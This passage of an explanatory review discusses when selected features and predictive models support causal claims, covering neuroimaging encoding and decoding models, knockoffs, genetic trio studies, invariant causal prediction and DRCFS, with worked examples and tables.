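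An analyst without the causal graph may not know whether another feature is a confounder or a mediator. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for such a feature, because omitting a confounder can make an effect appear where there is none. But controlling for a collider can do the same.

### Brain activity, stimuli and responses

Brain researchers use encoding models, which predict brain activity from the experimental condition, such as the picture a person is looking at, and decoding models, which predict the condition from brain activity. The surgeon in the earlier warning by Haufe and colleagues relied on the weights of a decoding model.

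*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) shows that causal interpretation also depends on the type of experiment. In a stimulus-based experiment, the condition comes before the brain activity, as when researchers play a sound and record the brain's reaction. In a response-based experiment, the brain activity comes first, as when researchers use it to predict which hand a person is about to move. Researchers can randomly assign stimuli but not responses.

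Relevance for encoding is marginal, so a brain feature needs only an association with the condition. Relevance for decoding is conditional on all the other brain features. Assuming faithfulness and enough data to detect every dependence, the rules for a single model are as follows:

| Experiment and model | If the feature is relevant | If the feature is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus, encoding | It is an effect of the stimulus | It is not an effect of the stimulus |
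| Stimulus, decoding | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Response, encoding | It may be a cause of the response | It is not a cause of the response |
| Response, decoding | No conclusion | No conclusion |

The first row is the most informative because a randomised stimulus has no common cause with brain activity. In a response-based experiment, a hidden process could affect both the recorded activity and the response.

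Decoding models are inconclusive in both experiments because, like other predictors, they can select suppressors and leave out indirect causes and effects.

Combining the two models allows further conclusions:

| Encoding | Decoding | Stimulus-based experiment | Response-based experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Relevant | Effect, direct or indirect | May be a cause |
| Relevant | Irrelevant | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
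| Irrelevant | Relevant | Not an effect, but helps to interpret other features | Not a cause, but helps to interpret other features |
| Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Neither | Neither |

The second row follows because direct causes and effects belong to the Markov blanket, so a decoder would need them.

Weichwald and colleagues apply this rule to a published claim that the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, improves memory by acting on the hippocampus. If the claim is right, amygdala activity should predict memory but add nothing once hippocampal activity is known. The same pattern would appear if the claimed chain were instead a fork, with the hippocampus affecting the amygdala and memory separately. Finding the pattern would therefore show only that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory, relative to the recorded regions.

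Another illustration of the rules uses recordings from electrodes on the scalp. Seventeen men saw an empty scene, the signal to rest, and then two balls, the signal to plan an arm movement. The researchers measured the strength of one brain rhythm in six sources. All six were relevant for encoding, but only two, in areas that handle movement and vision, were relevant for decoding. By the rules, the other four were indirect effects of the instruction, and at least one of those two was a direct effect.

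The four indirect effects are less certain than the rule implies, because they depend on treating a failure to detect relevance as evidence of irrelevance. The researchers accepted irrelevance when the p-value for the whole group exceeded 0.10, and one source had a p-value of only 0.126. Rest also came before planning every time, and the screen changed between the two, so the rhythms may have responded to the passage of time or the sight of the balls instead of the planning.

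For linear models, researchers can calculate an encoding model from a decoding model with the method that Haufe and colleagues proposed. If w contains the decoder's weights, Σₓ the covariances between channels and ŝ the decoder's output, the encoding pattern is

a = Σₓw / var(ŝ).

The numerator is each channel's covariance with the decoder's output, so it is zero for the heartbeat channel in the earlier example. Weichwald and colleagues note that if all the variables are jointly normal, an analyst can then apply the combined rules, because both models are available.

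The conversion does not turn a response-based experiment into a stimulus-based one. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the formula on recordings of a person speaking aloud to map the brain areas that contribute to a speech decoder. An area could appear on this map because it helps produce speech or because it reacts to the speaker's own voice.

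### Changing a prediction without changing the outcome

People sometimes use counterfactual explanations as advice on what to change, known as algorithmic recourse. But the change may affect only the model's output. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that alters a person's behaviour. If a model uses the behaviour to predict the condition, treating the behaviour would change the prediction, but the person would still have the condition.

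*Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction* (Blöbaum and Shimizu, 2017) adds that changing one feature in the world can change others. For example, a classifier might suggest that a higher dose of a medicine would make a patient count as healthy. If the dose also raises blood pressure and heart rate, the new prediction may differ from the one expected, and the patient may be worse off. The paper proposes a method that follows these changes through a causal graph to find the intervention that produces a desired prediction, although that intervention may still not produce the desired outcome.

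The four-feature system X₁ → X₂ → Y → X₃ ← X₄ shows the differences. The best predictor of Y is 0.5·X₂ + 0.5·X₃ − 0.5·X₄, and the table gives the results of raising a single feature by one unit.

| Feature | Change in output if only the recorded value changes | Change in output if the feature changes in the world | Change in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| X₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
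| X₄ | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wanted to raise Y and tested the model by editing its inputs would ignore X₁, even though changing it can raise Y. They might instead choose to change X₃, which would not help. Accounting for the knock-on changes corrects the figures for X₁, X₂ and X₄, but X₃ still appears useful. Blöbaum and Shimizu recommend predicting from the target's direct causes alone when the aim is to change the target. If there are no hidden common causes and the model is correct, an intervention then changes the average prediction and the average target by the same amount.

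Sometimes a person only needs the model's output to change. A loan applicant benefits from a higher score whether or not what raised it also makes repayment more likely, while a patient gains nothing from a lower predicted risk if the real risk stays the same. If many applicants changed a feature that had no effect on repayment, though, the bank would approve more loans that end in default, and the feature would become a worse predictor.

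## What further evidence can support a causal claim?

An experiment is the most direct way to find out whether a selected feature affects the target. But there are often too many features to test, and nobody can change most genes in people. Researchers therefore use several methods to look for stronger evidence in existing data, though each method supports a causal claim only if its own assumptions hold.

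### Finding the target's neighbours

Local causal discovery looks for the direct causes and direct effects of one target without working out the rest of the causal graph. It relies on a theorem that assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. Under this theorem, a feature is a direct cause or direct effect of the target exactly when the two remain dependent whichever other variables the analyst conditions on. Finding one set of variables that makes them independent is therefore enough to rule out a direct causal link between them.

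Testing every set is impossible in practice, because with 100 features there are 2⁹⁹ sets to try for each one. Aliferis and colleagues show that it is enough to try sets drawn from the direct causes of the feature and of the target. These are unknown at the start, so their algorithm HITON builds up a list of candidates as it goes:

1. Rank the features by their association with the target and drop those that have none.
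2. Add the highest-ranked remaining feature to the list.
3. Remove any feature on the list that is independent of the target given some set of the others on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no features remain.

In the four-feature system X₁ → X₂ → Y → X₃ ← X₄, step 1 drops X₄, which has no association with Y. X₂ and X₃ are added to the list and kept. X₁ is added last and then removed because it is independent of Y given X₂. The final list contains one cause and one effect of Y, but it does not show which is which. Finding the direction of the arrows requires further tests, and even these can fail to determine it when several graphs are equivalent.

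The list can also contain features that are not neighbours of the target. Suppose the target is Y, with Y → A → B, and another variable C acts on both A and B. Y and B are independent only when A and C are both held fixed. But C has no association with Y, so the search never adds C to the list and never removes B. A second search with B as the target excludes Y, because A and C are both neighbours of B. Symmetry correction keeps a pair only if each variable is on the other's list.

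Local discovery did well in the simulated networks described earlier, but those networks had no hidden variables. If a hidden variable acts on both a feature and the target, no set of measured variables separates them, and the feature stays on the list.

### Comparing features with fake copies

An analyst may also want to limit how many selections are false. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) does this by giving every feature a fake copy, called a knockoff. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must be made without using the target.

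The analyst then trains one model, such as a lasso, on the real and fake features together and calculates

Wⱼ = |weight on Xⱼ| − |weight on the copy of Xⱼ|.

If Xⱼ adds no information about the target once the other features are known, Xⱼ and its copy are equally likely to score higher in the model, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of negative values is therefore a rough estimate of how many positive ones are due to chance. If 40 features have a W above 0.5 and 4 have a W below −0.5, about 4 of the 40 (10 per cent) are probably false selections. The analyst uses the lowest cut-off that keeps the estimated percentage under a chosen limit.

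The relation between the features and the target can take any form, but the analyst has to know the distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues consider this realistic in genetics, where researchers know much more about how genetic variants occur together than about how they affect a disease.

They applied the method to 377,749 genetic variants in 4,913 people, 1,917 of whom had Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. They grouped correlated variants into 71,145 clusters and set the limit at 10 per cent. Making the copies involves chance, so they ran the method ten times. It selected 18 clusters per run on average, compared with 9 in the original analysis, which had tested variants one at a time. But of the 38 clusters selected at least once, only five were selected in every run.

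Candès and colleagues also compared their results with a later study of about 51,000 people. By their table, an average of 6.6 of the 18 clusters per run had no match in that study, even counting near matches. That is 37 per cent, well above the 10 per cent limit on the share of false findings. Some of the unmatched clusters may be real, since other research links genes near two of them to the disease, but the comparison doesn't confirm that the limit held. The researchers had to estimate the distribution of the variants, although the false share stayed within the limit when they combined real genetic data with a simulated disease.

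Even a perfect guarantee from knockoffs would not show that a selected feature affects Y, because knockoffs test only conditional relevance. With enough data from the four-feature system, they would correctly select X₂, X₃ and X₄ as conditionally relevant, although only X₂ affects Y.

### Inheritance as an experiment

In genetics, part of this problem disappears because a disease can't change the DNA a person was born with, but confounding remains. Bates, Sesia and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Inference in Genetic Trio Studies*, give the example of a study of cholesterol among Europeans and East Asians. If Europeans eat more dairy, any variant more common in Europe will be associated with high cholesterol, whether or not it affects cholesterol.

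Data on parents' DNA can separate genetic effects from confounding. Each parent has two versions of every chromosome and passes on a mixture of them, switching from one version to the other at random points. Once the parents' DNA is known, which version a child inherits at any point on the chromosome is random and does not depend on diet, income or ancestry. If the inherited version is still associated with a trait, then, as in a randomised trial, the association must be causal, and something on that chromosome must affect the trait.

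Bates and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. Measure how well a model predicts the trait from the children's real DNA.
2. Simulate "digital twins", other children that the same parents could have had, and measure how well the model predicts the trait from their DNA.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and count how often the twins do at least as well as the real children.

The p-value is (1 + this count) / (1 + the number of repetitions), so a count of 9 in 999 repetitions gives 0.01. Knockoffs also compare real features with simulated ones, but the causal conclusion here comes from holding the parents' DNA fixed and knowing that the random inheritance of that DNA is unrelated to confounders. A poor prediction model makes the test less sensitive but does not invalidate it.

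Children inherit neighbouring variants together, so this test can only point to a chromosome. A local version keeps each twin identical to the real child outside a chosen region. This makes the result more precise but leaves less data, because a child is informative only if the DNA inherited from a parent switches between that parent's two copies of the chromosome within the region. The chance of that is about 1 per cent per parent for a region of a million DNA letters.

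Bates and colleagues tested a variant on chromosome 20 that an earlier study had linked to autism, using 2,565 children and their parents. The p-value was 0.011 for the whole chromosome, 0.017 for a region of 4 million DNA letters and 0.237 for a region of 1 million. Across these families, the smallest region would contain only about 50 switches between a parent's two copies of the chromosome. The data therefore support an effect of something in the wider region, but not specifically of the variant. They also do not independently confirm the earlier finding, because that study included the same families.

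The test also doesn't show how the DNA acts on the trait, so the effect could be direct or indirect. And if a variant made people more likely to take part in the study, the test could detect that effect instead of one on the trait.

### Relations that stay the same

Other methods use differences between datasets, such as data from several hospitals or from before and after a change in policy. If the datasets, called environments, differ only in things other than the target's own mechanism, the relation between the target and its direct causes should be the same in all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this to look for direct causes:

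1. For every set of features, test whether the target's relation to the set is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Report only the features that belong to every remaining set.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable relation at most 5 per cent of the time, the true set of direct causes passes its test at least 95 per cent of the time. When it passes, no feature outside it can belong to every set that passes. The method therefore reports a false cause at most 5 per cent of the time, and this guarantee does not require faithfulness.

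Even with the guarantee, the method may find nothing. The table shows its output for the four-feature system with unlimited data, depending on how the second environment differs from the first.

| Change in the second environment | Sets that pass | Features reported |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ is higher | All that contain X₁ or X₂ | None |
| X₂ is higher | All that contain X₂ | X₂ |
| X₃ is higher | All that do not contain X₃ | None |
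| Y is higher for reasons outside the system | None | None |

The first row resembles an example in *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022), where two sets pass but share no features. *Orthogonal Structure Search for Efficient Causal Discovery from Observational Data* (2019) reports that the method often returns nothing and is too cautious for many practical uses. The method's search also doubles in size with each additional feature. More environments help, especially if they differ in varied ways, as *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) explains. In the simulations of *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017), changing different features in different environments worked better than changing all the features in every environment.

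In the last row of the table, an intervention on the target violates the method's main assumption. According to *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017), the method should then reject every set and report nothing, which is a harmless failure. But this depends on having enough data to reject every set. Suppose X₃ measures Y precisely, so that e₃ has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, and an outside intervention raises Y by 1 in the second environment. The relation between Y and X₂ then shifts by 1, which is easy to detect with 500 examples per environment. But because X₃ rises along with Y, the relation between Y and the pair X₃ and X₄ shifts by only about 0.003, while predictions from this pair are typically off by 0.1. The method would usually keep only sets that contain both X₃ and X₄ and report these two features as direct causes of Y.

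Hidden variables cause similar problems. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) points out that even the true direct causes can fail the test if they share a hidden cause with the target. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) states that no set of measured features should pass if the environment changes a hidden direct cause.

Peters and colleagues compared invariant prediction with six other procedures in 100 simulated settings. Invariant prediction kept its rate of false selections at or below 5 per cent, while the rate for every other method reached 40 per cent or more in some settings. In 23 settings, invariant prediction was the best at finding the exact set of direct causes, while a method that relies on non-normal noise was best in 54.

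### Ruling out effects of the target in advance

Sometimes an analyst knows that the target cannot have affected any of the features. Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues (2023), in *DRCFS*, show that this knowledge makes direct causes much easier to find. Their method, doubly robust causal feature selection, makes three assumptions:

- The target is a function of some of the measured features plus noise.
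- The noise is independent of all the features.
- The target does not act on any feature.

The features may share hidden causes with one another and may even affect each other in a cycle. The method then tests whether

χⱼ = E[(E[Y | X] − E[Y | X₋ⱼ])²]

is zero. This is the average squared change in the best prediction when feature j is missing. It is positive for each coin in exclusive-or, so the test can find context-dependent causes that filters miss.

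However, χⱼ also equals the rise in squared error when an analyst removes the feature and retrains the model. If the noise in the four-feature system is normal, the test would therefore select the same three features as knockoffs. The test measures predictive value, and its result supports a causal claim only under the assumptions. If the analyst knows that X₃ is an effect of Y and removes it, X₄ no longer helps predict Y, and only the true direct cause remains.

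With the same knowledge, researchers can interpret ordinary predictive models causally. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) requires a dataset that includes all direct causes of the target and nothing that the target affects. Changing one input while leaving the others unchanged then shows that feature's effect with its mediators held fixed. Recording the features before the outcome helps to meet the second condition but doesn't ensure it, because a disease can cause symptoms long before anyone diagnoses it.

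"Doubly robust" refers to how Quinzan and colleagues estimate χⱼ. They combine two estimates of each best prediction so that the bias is the average product of their errors. If both are typically off by 0.1, the bias is at most about 0.01. This protection is limited because both estimates approximate the same function, so data that make one inaccurate will probably affect the other too.

Quinzan and colleagues tested the method on one target in each of four benchmark networks. The last column of the table is calculated from the largest number of direct causes of any variable in that network.

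| Network | Features | Wrongly classified | Accuracy | Accuracy of selecting nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDES | 222 | 6 | 0.973 | At least 0.973 |
| ARTH150 | 106 | 9 | 0.915 | At least 0.943 |
| ALARM | 36 | 6 | 0.833 | At least 0.889 |
| MEHRA | 23 | 6 | 0.74 | At least 0.43 |

High accuracy is easy to reach when few features are causes. In three of the four networks, selecting no features would have been at least as accurate as using Quinzan and colleagues' method. They report that the method missed no direct causes, which is an achievement, so all its mistakes must have been false selections. In ALARM, where no variable has more than four direct causes, at least six of every ten selected features were wrong. The method is more useful for making a shortlist than for identifying causes.

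### Testing selected features by experiment

Yeast is one of the few cases where researchers could check many predicted causes against experiments. Peters and colleagues used measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. For each target gene, a prediction method first chose ten other genes as possible causes. Invariant prediction then narrowed these down by comparing normal yeast with two-thirds of the strains.

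The researchers tested the method on the remaining strains. If it identified gene A as a cause of gene B, they measured B's activity in the strain without A and counted the prediction as correct if that activity was in the top or bottom 1 per cent of its normal range. Six of the method's eight predictions were correct, whereas random guessing would be right 9.2 per cent of the time. Strong correlation was a poor predictor of a deletion's effects. Of the eight most strongly correlated pairs, only one was correct when the researchers used data from normal yeast alone, and two when they used all the data.

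However, the method found only eight pairs out of about 9 million. Its success also depended on the settings. With a looser requirement for how well the model fitted, 9 out of 21 predictions were correct. Each deletion provided only one measurement of the target gene, so a prediction could look right or wrong by chance.

The experiments also tested a weaker claim than direct causation. Invariant prediction is meant to identify direct causes, but deleting a gene and letting the rest of the cell respond shows the gene's total effect. To isolate the direct effect of gene A on a target B, a researcher also has to control the mediator, for instance by deleting A in a strain that already lacks the suspected mediator M. If A acts on B only through M, deleting A in that strain will not change B.

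Deleting A can also have no effect in a strain without M if A acts on B directly but needs M to be present, as in B = A·M. A researcher should therefore test the effect of A with M held at more than one level. Aliferis and colleagues define an indirect cause as one that has no effect for some setting of the other variables, which would wrongly make A indirect. Quinzan and colleagues call a cause direct if it has an effect for at least one setting of the others, which gives the right answer here.

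Showing that an effect depends on context requires varying the context, because opposite effects in different contexts can average out to zero, as in exclusive-or. A statistically significant effect in one context and a non-significant effect in another do not establish that the effects differ. If the estimated effects are 10 and 6, each with a standard error of 4, only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 4 with a standard error of 5.7, so the data are compatible with no difference.

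Detecting a difference in an effect between two contexts takes more data than detecting the average effect. An experiment estimates the average effect by comparing two halves of the participants, but it must split them into four quarters to estimate the difference between contexts, which doubles the standard error. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many participants, and a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

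The table lists the minimum evidence each kind of claim needs. When the experiment is not possible, methods such as invariant prediction can support a claim about direct causes, but only if their assumptions hold.

| Claim | Least evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| X helps to predict Y | A model predicts new examples better with X than without it | The model's future users will apply it to similar examples |
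| X affects Y by some route | Y changes when X is set at random, by an experimenter or by inheritance | Setting X changes nothing else that acts on Y |
| X affects Y directly | Y changes with X while an experimenter holds the named mediators fixed | No unnamed mediator lies between X and Y |
| X affects Y indirectly through M | Setting X changes M, and setting M changes Y while X is fixed | Both steps happen in the same individuals, over the same range of M |
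| The effect of X depends on C | A direct test finds different effects of X at different values of C, on a stated scale | C itself causes the difference, unless the experimenter also set C |
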